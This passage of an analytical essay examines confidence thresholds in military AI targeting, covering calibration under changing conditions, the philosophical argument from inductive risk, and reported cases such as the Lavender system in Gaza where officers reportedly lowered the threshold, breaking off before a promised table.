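Calibration is always relative to a particular set of images. Elkan's formula can correct the probabilities for a new region that differs only in its proportion of targets, but there is no general formula for cases where the targets or their surroundings look different. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier calibrated on images of postal and house numbers had an ECE of about 1.5% on images of the same kind and 16.2% on a different collection of handwritten digits. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, reports that scores can become too high or too low after such a change, and that the error can vary with an object's type, size and position in the image. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that some models were overconfident specifically in the cloudy areas of satellite images.

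The best-known military example dates from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program to the news site Defense One, which reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90%, and blamed the training data. If a quarter of the objects it identified as missiles were missiles, a threshold of 0.90 would have implied that missing a missile was three times as bad as a false alarm. The figures come from a talk, though, and the article doesn't give the number of trials or separate false alarms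 from missed missiles.

More recent tests on military vehicles have measured accuracy but not calibration. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 ground-level photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its mean average precision, a summary of how well it finds and labels objects on a scale from 0 to 100, was 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. The covered vehicles were mostly still easy to see, and the difficulty was telling one type from another. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the news site Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

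Weather also affects performance. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested 18 types of vehicle and found that scattered obstructions such as snow and rain reduced performance more than solid ones did. Conditions vary a great deal even within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran an off-the-shelf classifier on military vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine, and its accuracy was 81% on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third.

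Lower accuracy doesn't by itself ruin calibration. If the scores fell as far as the accuracy did, a vehicle scoring 0.90 would be as likely to be a target as before, and the system would flag fewer vehicles. An experiment with radar images of ships suggests that scores often don't fall. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two types of ship, then tested how well low confidence picked out a third. With fishing boats as the unfamiliar type in one dataset, the best of six models had an AUROC of 0.42. In a random pair of one fishing boat and one familiar ship, the fishing boat got the higher confidence about 58% of the time, so a threshold on that score would protect fishing crews less well than chance. Results varied widely, and the best AUROC for fishing boats in the other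 dataset was 0.75.

An enemy can also change conditions deliberately. A force may learn from experience how rain affects its scores, but an enemy can adapt. Opponents who find out which features raise the score can build decoys with those features or hide launchers in vehicles without them. Suppose they add 100 decoys that score about 0.90 to the 1,000 vehicles in the table. The share of real targets in the top group then falls from 60% (90 of 150) to 36% (90 of 250). If they hide launchers in bakery vans instead, the force may retrain its classifier to catch them, which will also raise the scores of real bakery vans.

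### How far testing and recalibration can help

Recalibration works well when the new data resemble the data used to fit it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested how well the scores of two object detectors indicate whether a region of an image is empty. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.99 to 0.54, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.002. But when the researchers tried the correction on regions of a different size, the error returned to about its original level. A commander who wants to know whether a courtyard is clear of people therefore cannot rely on a correction fitted to regions of another size.

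Field testing can supply data from the right conditions, but the samples must be large. To check that vehicles scoring about 0.90 are targets 90% of the time, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 140 independent vehicles with known identities and scores close to 0.90. Testing ten combinations of weather, terrain and camouflage would require about 1,400. Combat doesn't readily supply this data, since units seldom have a reason to go back and check a vehicle that the system didn't flag.

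Stein and colleagues recovered a little under half of the loss by using an image generator to add camouflage to a quarter of their training images, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. But the average score on camouflage made to defeat several kinds of sensor fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although the results varied enough between training runs that the fall may be chance. Training the image generator on a few real examples of that camouflage raised the score to 79.8, but this required knowing what the camouflage looks like.

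Another approach is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that the system can withhold an answer or refer the case to a person. Awais and colleagues measured the distance between each ship's image and the training examples in the network's internal representation. For one type of unfamiliar ship, this distance had an AUROC of 0.88 in one dataset but 0.49, no better than guessing, in the other. Distance was also a poor predictor of the network's mistakes on familiar types of ship. A lorry that looks like a launcher may not differ from the training data in any way that such a detector can measure.

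Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, had more success with radar images of vehicles. They trained networks to recognise ten types of vehicle and reject all others, then tested them on types left out of training. A single network trained only on simulated images separated known from unknown vehicles with an AUROC of 0.82. Adding 250 real images and averaging 25 networks raised this to 0.95. Averaging 25 networks trained only on simulated images gave 0.80, slightly worse than the single network, so more computing power did not make up for the missing real data. Even the best version put only about three quarters of all the vehicles in the right category.

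Rejecting unfamiliar objects requires its own threshold, and setting it requires another judgment about errors. Flynn and colleagues chose the cut-off with the largest difference between the share of unknown vehicles it rejected and the share of known targets it wrongly rejected, which gives the two error rates equal weight. In a region with 49 non-targets for every target, this would treat one missed target as equal to 49 wrongly accepted vehicles. The method was reasonable for comparing systems in a laboratory, but a force that copied it there would adopt that weighting. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* still lists uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution learning among the tasks for future research.

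### Matching a profile and being a lawful target

All of these methods are meant to improve estimates of whether an object looks like the stored profile. Whether someone may lawfully attack the object is a separate question, and a single score can blur the two, especially if the screen displays "target" when the classifier has only recognised a shape. The detectors in the infrared studies above find people, and even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 for "person" does not indicate whether the person is a soldier or a farmer.

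Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a 95% probability that a man is carrying a rifle. Suppose also that 60% of the men with rifles in the area are fighters, and the rest are guards, police officers and herders. If nobody without a rifle is a fighter, the probability that this man is a fighter is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Even certainty that he has a rifle would raise that only to 60%. The 60% figure comes from information about the area, which may be wrong or out of date. The man's legal status may also depend on what he is doing.

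*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in *Technology and Society* by a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot, distinguishes between people certifying that a target is legitimate and the weapon then recognising it. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the mistake came at the first stage. Faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates, and better recognition of the building there would not have corrected them.

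The same problem arises in a strike on 28 February 2026, when a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials. As Military Times reports, the building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Neither account attributes the strike to a misread image. Software that compared the building with an old photograph might have correctly reported a match with high confidence, even though the building was now a school.

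Images can contain some evidence of legal status, but a classifier may weigh it badly. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined case in which a harpoon on a fishing boat raises the boat's score for "military". A heat map of the areas that influenced the score shows the operator what went wrong. A heat map would not help with a fishing boat that was laying mines out of sight.

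A developer could try to close the gap by training a classifier on images labelled "lawful target" and "not a lawful target". In principle, this classifier's scores could also be calibrated. Where lawful and unlawful targets look the same, it would give them the same middling score, which would at least reflect the real uncertainty. But it would need reliable labels for thousands of past cases, including people whom nobody ever identified, and its scores would reflect the legal judgments of whoever assigned those labels.

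Visual recognition is much stronger evidence of military status for some targets than for others. An incoming missile or an air-defence radar is military by nature, so recognising it largely establishes its status. For a lorry, a house or a man with a rifle, most of the evidence about status lies outside the image, so a threshold on visual similarity resolves only a small part of whether the target is military.

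## Whether setting a threshold is a value judgment

Even when confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, someone has to decide how sure a force ought to be before it treats a vehicle as a target. At a score of 0.91, for example, they must decide whether nine mistakes in a hundred are too many. Philosophers of science call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence "inductive risk". Many of them conclude that anyone who sets a standard of evidence makes a value judgment. In targeting, that would make the choice between 0.90 and 0.95 a moral one, even if the person who enters the number thinks of it as a software setting.

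### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter into scientific reasoning itself, and not only into the choice of what to study. Put in terms of targeting, the argument runs as follows:

1. Evidence never makes a classification completely certain.
2. Anyone who acts on a classification therefore needs a standard for when the evidence is strong enough.
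3. The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.
4. So whoever sets the standard makes a value judgment.

Rudner argued that an inspector certifying that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much stronger evidence than one checking a batch of belt buckles for defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever consciously asked themselves that question.

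The argument originally concerned the final step of an inquiry, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended it to earlier steps, such as choosing methods and interpreting data. Her examples come from studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists have to choose a level of statistical significance, and a more lenient level produces more false alarms and fewer missed effects. A false alarm may lead to needless regulation that costs industry money, while a missed effect may lead to weak regulation that harms public health. Douglas concludes that scientists need to consider such consequences while they do the research, not only when somebody applies the results.

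*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca 2021) applies the argument to programs that sort cases into two classes. In its main example, a bank uses a classifier to separate low-risk from high-risk loan applicants. A bank that values taking financial risks will think it worse to turn away a good customer than to lend to a bad one, while a bank that values security will think the opposite. The two preferences give different cost ratios, and training with different ratios produces different models from the same data. The bank cannot learn from its records of past loans which preference it ought to have.

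### How well the premises hold in targeting

Rudner's argument matters more when the scores of targets and non-targets overlap more. Evidence never makes the classification of a distant lorry certain, but hardly anything civilian resembles an incoming missile on radar. If every missile scored above 0.99 and everything else scored below 0.01, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9 would flag exactly the same objects, and the choice between them would have no moral importance. Rudner could still say that no classification is ever completely certain, but that would make very little difference.

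The need for a standard of sufficient evidence is more controversial, at least in science. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) rely on the philosopher Isaac Levi's 1960 distinction between accepting a claim as true and acting on it. A scientist who accepts a result uses it as a basis for further research. A government that acts on the result has to weigh the social consequences, and it may reasonably act on weak evidence even if no scientist considers the claim established. Engineers also rely on Newtonian mechanics although they know it is false. Uygun Tunç and Tunç conclude that the consequences of acting wrongly should not affect what scientists accept.

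That is a serious objection to Rudner's account of science, but it mostly doesn't apply to targeting thresholds. A targeting threshold exists only to trigger an action, either an attack or a mark on an analyst's screen. The system will act as if a vehicle scoring 0.91 is a launcher even if nobody believes it is one. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves treat how much evidence a practical goal requires as a separate question, one where social and moral values are relevant.

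A force might try to avoid setting a standard by taking a second look at doubtful cases. This replaces one threshold with two and also requires a judgment about the harm from delay. Suppose that a misidentified civilian counts as 9 units of harm and a missed threat as 1, and that a second look always reveals the truth but adds 0.2 units of harm through lost time and danger to the crew. The second look is the best option for any vehicle whose probability of being a target is between 0.20 and about 0.98. If delay adds 0.5 units, the range shrinks to between 0.50 and about 0.94. A more cautious procedure can save many lives, but someone still has to decide how much danger to the crew is acceptable in return.

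The claim that the standard depends on how bad each mistake would be must be read broadly enough to include moral views that don't compare harms. Someone might refuse to weigh civilian deaths against missed threats, and hold that nobody may be attacked unless the attacker is at least 95% sure they are a legitimate target, whatever the consequences. That threshold still rests on a moral view about what attackers owe the people they might kill.

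Uygun Tunç and Tunç also object that the argument sets no limit on how far values may move a standard. Douglas allows values an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence is enough, but not a direct one, in which they count as evidence themselves. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that a lenient enough standard makes the two roles indistinguishable, because almost any claim will pass it. Similarly, a commander who badly wants more targets could lower the threshold to 0.01, and the system would flag nearly everything. This may be a reason to keep values out of the standard in science, but in targeting it is a reason for rules that set a minimum threshold, and those rules also rest on values.

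The least secure part of the argument is its conclusion that whoever sets the standard makes a value judgment. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between the reasons that motivate a choice and the reasons that could justify it. In Ward's example, a politician votes for better healthcare for the elderly because he owns a nursing home company, but defends the vote by pointing to inequalities in care. Similarly, a developer may set a threshold merely by convention, but nobody could justify using it on a battlefield without appealing to values. Rudner made a similar reservation, saying that his argument concerns what a proper analysis of scientific method must include, not what each scientist actually thinks.

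### Showing the score and letting the commander choose

Jeffrey (1956) answered Rudner's 1953 article in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to the people who will act on it.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a monkey. The same probability of contamination might be low enough for the monkey but too high for the child. In that case, a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe gives at least one of them the wrong answer. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would deny the monkey a vaccine that was good enough. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" doesn't specify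 who will receive it, so nobody can tell from the hypothesis alone how bad a mistake would be.

There is a strong case for software that displays its confidence score, say 0.91, and lets the commander decide whether that is high enough to act on. The same score may help a force decide where to send a drone for a closer look, which road a convoy should avoid, or what to bomb. An error wastes some fuel in the first case, delays the convoy by an hour in the second and kills several people in the third, so no single threshold suits all three. An engineer who builds in one threshold ignores these differences, making the same mistake as a scientist who declares a vaccine safe for everybody.

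Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.91 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.91, and that accepting hypotheses requires values. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his own position. He wrote that the argument seemed to lead to this position, and conceded that the position's difficulties might be fatal.

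Rudner's reply applies to machine learning, because somebody must decide when a score is reliable enough to display as a probability. Suppose a developer's tests show that vehicles scoring 0.90 are targets 90% of the time, to within 5 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, so a commander who sets the threshold at 0.90 may in effect be using a cost ratio anywhere from about 5.7 to 19. That may be accurate enough for planning a drone's route but not for a weapon. A developer can avoid making this decision for the commander by reporting the margin of error along with the score, though the margin itself depends on assumptions, such as that the test vehicles resemble the ones in the field.

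Time is another obstacle. An analyst who spent five seconds on each of 10,000 vehicles would need about 14 hours, so in practice the software has to choose which to show. Many displays will also replace the number with a colour or a word such as "likely", and every such category needs a cut-off. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

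Nobody looks at an autonomous weapon's score before the strike. But Jeffrey also allowed a second solution, in which the scientist decides separately about the hypothesis for each use. A commander who sets a threshold for one mission, knowing where the weapon will search and who lives there, comes close to this. Jeffrey's objection therefore leaves the value judgment in the threshold, but it is a good reason to have someone who knows how the force will use the result make that judgment.

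### Choices made before anyone sees a score

Douglas and Karaca would reply that other people have already made value-laden choices that affect a score by the time a commander sees it. How much this weakens Jeffrey's proposal depends on whether the commander can undo those choices.

A classifier learns what a target is from examples that people have labelled. Karaca, citing the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, notes that value judgments can affect these labels. In the earlier example, only 60% of the men with rifles were fighters. If annotators label all of them "fighter", a man who scores 0.95 has only a 57% chance of being one. A threshold of 0.95 appears to treat one misidentified civilian as equal to 19 missed threats, but it actually treats one as equal to about 1.3. The commander can't correct this by raising the threshold, because even a score of 1 would mean only a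 60% chance. Correcting it requires new labels and retraining, or independent information about who the men are.

Labelling can also involve a hidden threshold. If two annotators call a blurred shape a launcher and a third calls it a lorry, a majority rule produces the label "launcher" and omits the disagreement. Later users can see that disagreement only if the developer kept the individual votes.

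Karaca puts most emphasis on the choice of error weights in training. A developer may tell the learning algorithm to penalise some mistakes more than others, for example by counting a missed target as ten times as bad as a false positive. This multiplies the model's odds of a target by ten, so a vehicle with a 50% chance of being a launcher scores 0.91. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.90, intending to treat a false positive as nine times as bad as a missed target, actually treats it as only 0.9 times as bad. The threshold would have to be about 0.99 to give the intended weighting.

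A commander who knows the weight can reverse its effect by dividing the odds by ten. The correction is exact only if the model was flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. A simpler model may rely on different features when the weights change, and adjusting its scores afterwards does not reproduce the model the developer would have trained with equal weights. If the program outputs only yes or no, like the loan classifier in Karaca's example, the commander has no odds to correct.

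A developer can often train a model to estimate probabilities and leave the error costs for later, which qualifies Karaca's claim that modellers need to make social value judgments to set those costs. Equal weights are not neutral if the program's own yes or no is the final answer, because they then treat missing a target and wrongly identifying one as equally bad. They do much less harm if the program passes on its full set of probabilities, because somebody else can then apply different costs.

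**The metric that selects the model.** Developers usually train several models and keep the one with the best result on some summary measure. Karaca considers whether a metric is appropriate to be a purely factual matter, unaffected by social values. The invented example of 10,000 vehicles, 200 of them real targets, suggests otherwise. Suppose three models make the following errors:

| Model | Missed threats | False positives | Accuracy | F1 score | True positive rate minus false positive rate |
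|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | **98.9%** | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 98 | 98.6% | **0.70** | 0.79 |
| C | 10 | 490 | 95.0% | 0.43 | **0.90** |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is high only when both are high. Each of the three metrics gives the best score to a different model. Accuracy weights false positives and missed threats equally. For small changes around Model B, the F1 score weights a false positive about half as much as a missed threat, and it never weights a false positive more. The difference between the two rates, as noted earlier, weights one missed threat the same as 49 false positives. A developer who believes that misidentifying a civilian is worse than missing a threat should therefore not rely on any of these metrics to choose the model.

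Karaca is right that counting a model's errors, such as Model B's 98 false positives, is a factual matter. But combining the two error counts into one number requires weighing them against each other. Karaca also recommends the F1 score over a ROC curve when one class is rare, because F1 accounts for the imbalance. The table shows why this is sensible advice for comparing models on rare cases, and why it isn't enough to decide which model a force should use in a city.

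Karaca accepts that values affect the choice of test data, for instance when developers require it to be free of discrimination. If a military test set contains hundreds of lorries and only two buses, mistaking every bus for a troop carrier will barely lower a model's score on any of these metrics.

A buyer who receives the error counts can recalculate the comparison with other weights, but this helps little if the developer has deleted the models it rejected. If the three rows are three settings of one model, the buyer can move the threshold.

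The software's default threshold is the easiest of these choices to undo. A user who can open the settings can change it from 0.5 to 0.9 in seconds, provided the developer has documented what the score means. If the developer has locked the setting, or the software shows only the word "target", the user may not know there is a threshold to change.

An object detector usually discards many of the boxes it proposes before displaying the rest. It deletes those with very low scores, and where several boxes overlap, it typically keeps only the highest-scoring one. Suppose a detector deletes everything that scores below 0.25. A commander who lowers the display threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 will then see vehicles that scored between 0.25 and 0.50, but not a camouflaged launcher that scored 0.20, and the display will not show that anything is missing.

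The same filter can endanger civilians. If the detector also looks for people, and a woman in a shaded courtyard scores 0.20 as a person, the filter removes her box and the courtyard looks empty. Although a high cut-off for "launcher" protects civilians from misidentification, one for "person" can hide them from an attacker who is checking whether anyone is nearby. A developer who applies one cut-off to every category, perhaps only to keep the screen tidy, has made both decisions. The user can reverse them only if the system stores the discarded boxes or the original images, and someone has time to check them.

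Jeffrey's division of labour can therefore work, but only if the developer gives the commander or their staff the labelling rules, the training weights, the error counts for each model and a way to recover discarded detections, along with the score. Even then, a commander in the field can't relabel the training data.

### Whether learning algorithms themselves carry values

Some philosophers go further and argue that values are part of how learning algorithms work. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson (2024) asks whether an algorithm could be free of values even with unbiased data and unprejudiced engineers. She starts from the premise that a finite set of examples never determines a general rule. Many rules fit the same thousand images of lorries and launchers but classify the next one differently, so every algorithm needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules.

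Johnson argues that no sharp line separates such preferences from social values, even though they look purely scientific. Her example is a sleeping drug tested on the assumption that men's metabolism was typical of everyone's. This simplified the science, but it led women to take doses that were too high. Johnson also uses the argument from inductive risk. A program that recognises human shapes can be fairly inaccurate if it only switches on an office light, but not if it steers a car around pedestrians.

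Sterkenburg accepts that values other than accuracy inevitably enter the design of learning algorithms, but thinks Johnson reaches that conclusion too quickly. He separates general learning rules, such as choosing the model with the fewest errors on the training data, from assumptions about a particular subject. The general rules have mathematical justifications that do not depend on anyone's politics, and the assumptions can reflect only what people know about the subject.

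Sterkenburg's example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. They designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts, and that a slightly shifted or distorted 7 is still a 7. They had good reason to believe that this would make the network more accurate. They made other decisions for practical reasons. For instance, they trained the network to minimise squared error because the training method needs a measure that changes smoothly, unlike a plain count of mistakes. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with the social and ethical values that interest Johnson.

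Sterkenburg's picture is more useful for thresholds. Assuming that a launcher looks much the same on the left of an image as on the right involves no judgment about whose life matters. But a designer who assumes, for simplicity, that civilian vehicles look the same in every country is closer to the drug trial case, because farmers with unfamiliar vehicles will be harmed when the assumption is wrong. Calling both assumptions value-laden makes the second kind harder to find. The dispute also does not refute the argument from inductive risk. Sterkenburg does not assess that argument in detail, and notes that philosophers generally regard it as the strongest argument for values in science.

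### When someone else has set the policy

An engineer might accept all this and still deny making any value judgment. Suppose a commander decides that misidentifying one civilian is as bad as missing nine threats, and asks for a matching threshold. If the scores are calibrated, the engineer calculates the threshold as 0.90 and enters it. A colleague with opposite moral views would get the same answer. Setting the threshold is then technical, although the threshold expresses the commander's values.

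Karaca's own account allows a modeller to set error costs without sharing the users' attitude to risk. The modeller sets these costs according to the users' "inductive risk profile", meaning how much risk of error they can tolerate. Finding out what a bank or a commander is prepared to risk is a factual task that the modeller can do correctly.

The defence works only as far as the policy is specific. An instruction to "keep civilian harm to a minimum consistent with the mission" fits a threshold of 0.90 and one of 0.99, although the two imply very different ratios between the harm of a false identification and the harm of a missed one. An engineer who picks one of them has supplied the missing judgment. Even an exact ratio does not settle whether a wrongly flagged ambulance counts as one error or several, whether men with rifles belong in the training data as fighters, or how large a margin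 of error in the scores is acceptable. An engineer who answers these questions alone, instead of sending them back to the commander, is no longer just carrying out a policy.

An engineer ordered to treat one missed threat as equal to fifty misidentified civilians can calculate the threshold without making a value judgment. Agreeing to carry out that policy is a separate moral matter, and the engineer may still be wrong to hand over the threshold.

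A system can also go into use without anyone having weighed the errors. The developer keeps the learning software's default of 0.5, the buyer assumes the developer had a reason for it, and the commander never opens the settings. A vehicle that scores 0.51 still becomes a target, just as it would if someone had judged a false alarm and a missed target equally bad. Any of the three could have changed the number, so leaving it at 0.5 was a choice, and it needs the same moral justification as any other threshold. The argument from inductive risk establishes that the justification is needed, but not that the engineer has to provide it. A commander, a ministry or a legislature could decide how the errors compare and leave the engineer only the arithmetic.

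## Who sets thresholds in practice

Public evidence doesn't show that engineers usually set the confidence thresholds in the targeting software they write. In the best-documented case, an Israeli system called Lavender, the intelligence officers who used the software reportedly lowered its threshold when they ran short of targets. In 2017, the Pentagon relaxed the standard of certainty for American strikes in Somalia. Published sources reveal very little about who sets thresholds for autonomous weapons.

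Engineers may also make more of these choices than the known cases suggest. Some officers who lower a threshold under pressure may later talk to a journalist, but when a developer leaves a default in place and nobody thinks about it again, there is no one to interview.

### Weapons with a threshold fixed before launch

In the configurations described earlier, based on the Harpy and the SPICE-250, before launch people set how certain a match must be. Sari assigns this task to the operator, but "operator" could cover several arrangements. The manufacturer might deliver the weapon with a fixed setting, offer a few settings to choose from, or let a squadron enter its own value before each mission. With a fixed setting, the pilot who launches the weapon is responsible for using it, but an engineer chose the number. The manufacturers' statements that Sari quotes describe how the two weapons find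 and recognise targets, but not which of these arrangements applies.

Rafael, which makes the SPICE-250, lets each customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the weapon may attack another target if it can't find the one assigned to it. Customers may also set the confidence threshold, but this arrangement doesn't show that they do. An air force can write a rule about second targets in a sentence, but to choose a sensible threshold it needs test results that the manufacturer may have and it may not.

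Military staffs do set some standards for sensors in advance. According to Sari, target selection standards under NATO doctrine prescribe how accurate and recent a detection system's data must be. They cover, for example, the permitted error in a target's location and the minimum size of an object. None of Sari's examples is a confidence score. A system could meet all of them with a confidence threshold of 0.60 or 0.95, so a staff officer who checked only those standards would not notice the difference.

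Sari also considers whether a weapon might adjust its own threshold. Rafael advertises that the SPICE-250 learns the characteristics of its targets. If that meant the weapon could change its target profiles or the certainty it requires, Sari argues, it would be unclear whether the weapon was applying a human legal judgment or changing it. But Rafael describes the learning as happening before the strike, which fits a more ordinary arrangement where engineers train the network and the threshold then stays the same.

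### Lavender's shifting bar

Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, relies mainly on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. According to them, Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for other people who shared them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, recommends such a system without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

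The army needed this software because it had changed its policy on whom to attack. In earlier wars, it had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each case. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever their rank. A senior officer whom the reporters call B. said the army hadn't routinely tracked junior members and didn't know who they were.

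About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. said that he added nothing except a stamp of approval and spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women in their ranks.

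B. said the number of people marked reached 37,000 at its peak, but changed all the time depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Officers were under constant pressure to produce more targets, he said, and on days when no target had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

B.'s "bar" seems to combine two settings. Officers can lower the rating at which a person becomes a target, so that someone rated 75 qualifies. Or they can widen the definition of an operative. B. said that when they did this, the system began to mark civil defence workers and police officers, who did not really endanger soldiers. A test can detect the first change, because more of the people marked will turn out not to be operatives. It may miss the second, because if the testers also define police officers as operatives, they will count marking one as correct.

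Developers had also influenced that definition. A source who worked with the military data science team said that Lavender's training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Such choices make the system more likely to mark other civilians who communicate in similar ways. Raising the threshold can't undo those choices.

The army's data specialists may have set the initial threshold as well. In a 2023 lecture, the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as Colonel Yoav, described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people take the final decisions. If "we" meant his centre, military technical staff chose the threshold under a colonel who was both engineer and commander, so the choice cannot be assigned to engineers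 or commanders alone. The testimony most naturally suggests that specialists supplied the ratings and at least an initial threshold, and that officers producing targets later went below it. In the quoted remarks, B. does not say who authorised the change.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

The Israeli military denied having a kill list of the kind described or using AI to incriminate people, and said that such systems were only "auxiliary tools". It said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

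The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what each was in a position to know. Only B. explicitly mentions a lower threshold, and the reporters inserted the words explaining that he meant Lavender's rating. He doesn't say how far the officers lowered the threshold or how often. But Colonel Yoav's lecture, which predates the war, supports the more basic claim that the army had a system of this kind with an adjustable threshold.

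Both sides could also be partly right about the review of targets. A directive may require a full examination of each person while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Neither the military's description of its rules nor the accounts of six officers can establish what officers did in every unit.

If B.'s account of the checks is accurate, reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would have taken one person about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would have taken about 12,300 hours, or around 12 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. Even 20 minutes might have been too short to establish whether someone was a militant, but the comparison suggests that the checks were short partly because of a choice about staff. Another intelligence source defended that choice, saying a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and time, and that the army was willing to accept the errors.

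### What the 10% error figure means

The sources told +972 Magazine that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. This figure is the share of marked people in the hand-checked sample who were wrongly marked, so Lavender's precision in that sample was about 90%. It is not the false positive rate. A 10% false positive rate would mean that the system had wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's civilians, more than 200,000 people.

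An error share of 10% across the full list of 37,000 would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. They make up only about 0.16% of all the non-operatives in a population of 2.3 million, which is the false positive rate. Both percentages describe the same 3,700 people, so a spokesperson could truthfully quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

The 10% error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of sampling error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which means between 2,400 and 5,000 people wrongly marked on a list of 37,000. The staff also reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. If 80 of every 100 people marked were fighters, 10 were police officers employed by the Hamas government and 10 had no connection to Hamas, Lavender would be 90% accurate at finding people affiliated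 with Hamas but only 80% accurate at finding fighters.

The sample also can't show what happened after officers lowered the threshold. Suppose the original threshold marked 30,000 people, 90% of them correctly, and a lower one added 7,000, of whom 60% were operatives. The list would grow by less than a quarter, but the number of people wrongly marked would almost double, from 3,000 to 5,800. Precision for the whole list would fall only to about 84%, which would hide how unreliable the new names were. Adding them would make sense only to someone who thought wrongly marking one person was no worse than missing 1.5 operatives.

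Assessing the trade-off also requires the miss rate, which these figures don't include. If Gaza had 40,000 operatives and Lavender correctly marked 33,300, it missed 17% of them. If there were 60,000, it missed 45%, though precision would be 90% in both cases. Without the miss rate at two or more thresholds, nobody can work out what the army gained by lowering the threshold, or whether a stricter one would have spared many civilians with little military disadvantage.

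Some of the reported errors had nothing to do with the threshold. B. said that an operative sometimes gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that the army would then bomb that man in his house with his family. The rating may have been right about the operative, and a higher threshold would still have allowed the attack, because the mistake was assuming that he still had the phone. According to the sources, the army bombed targets at home, usually at night when their families were there, so one error could kill several people. The number of civilians killed through such errors can therefore differ from the number of people wrongly marked.

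### How a demand for targets can set a threshold

Someone who has never opened the software's settings can set the threshold by demanding a fixed number of targets. The table shows how this might happen in an invented system when a commander asks for 100 targets a day and the officers start with the highest-rated candidates.

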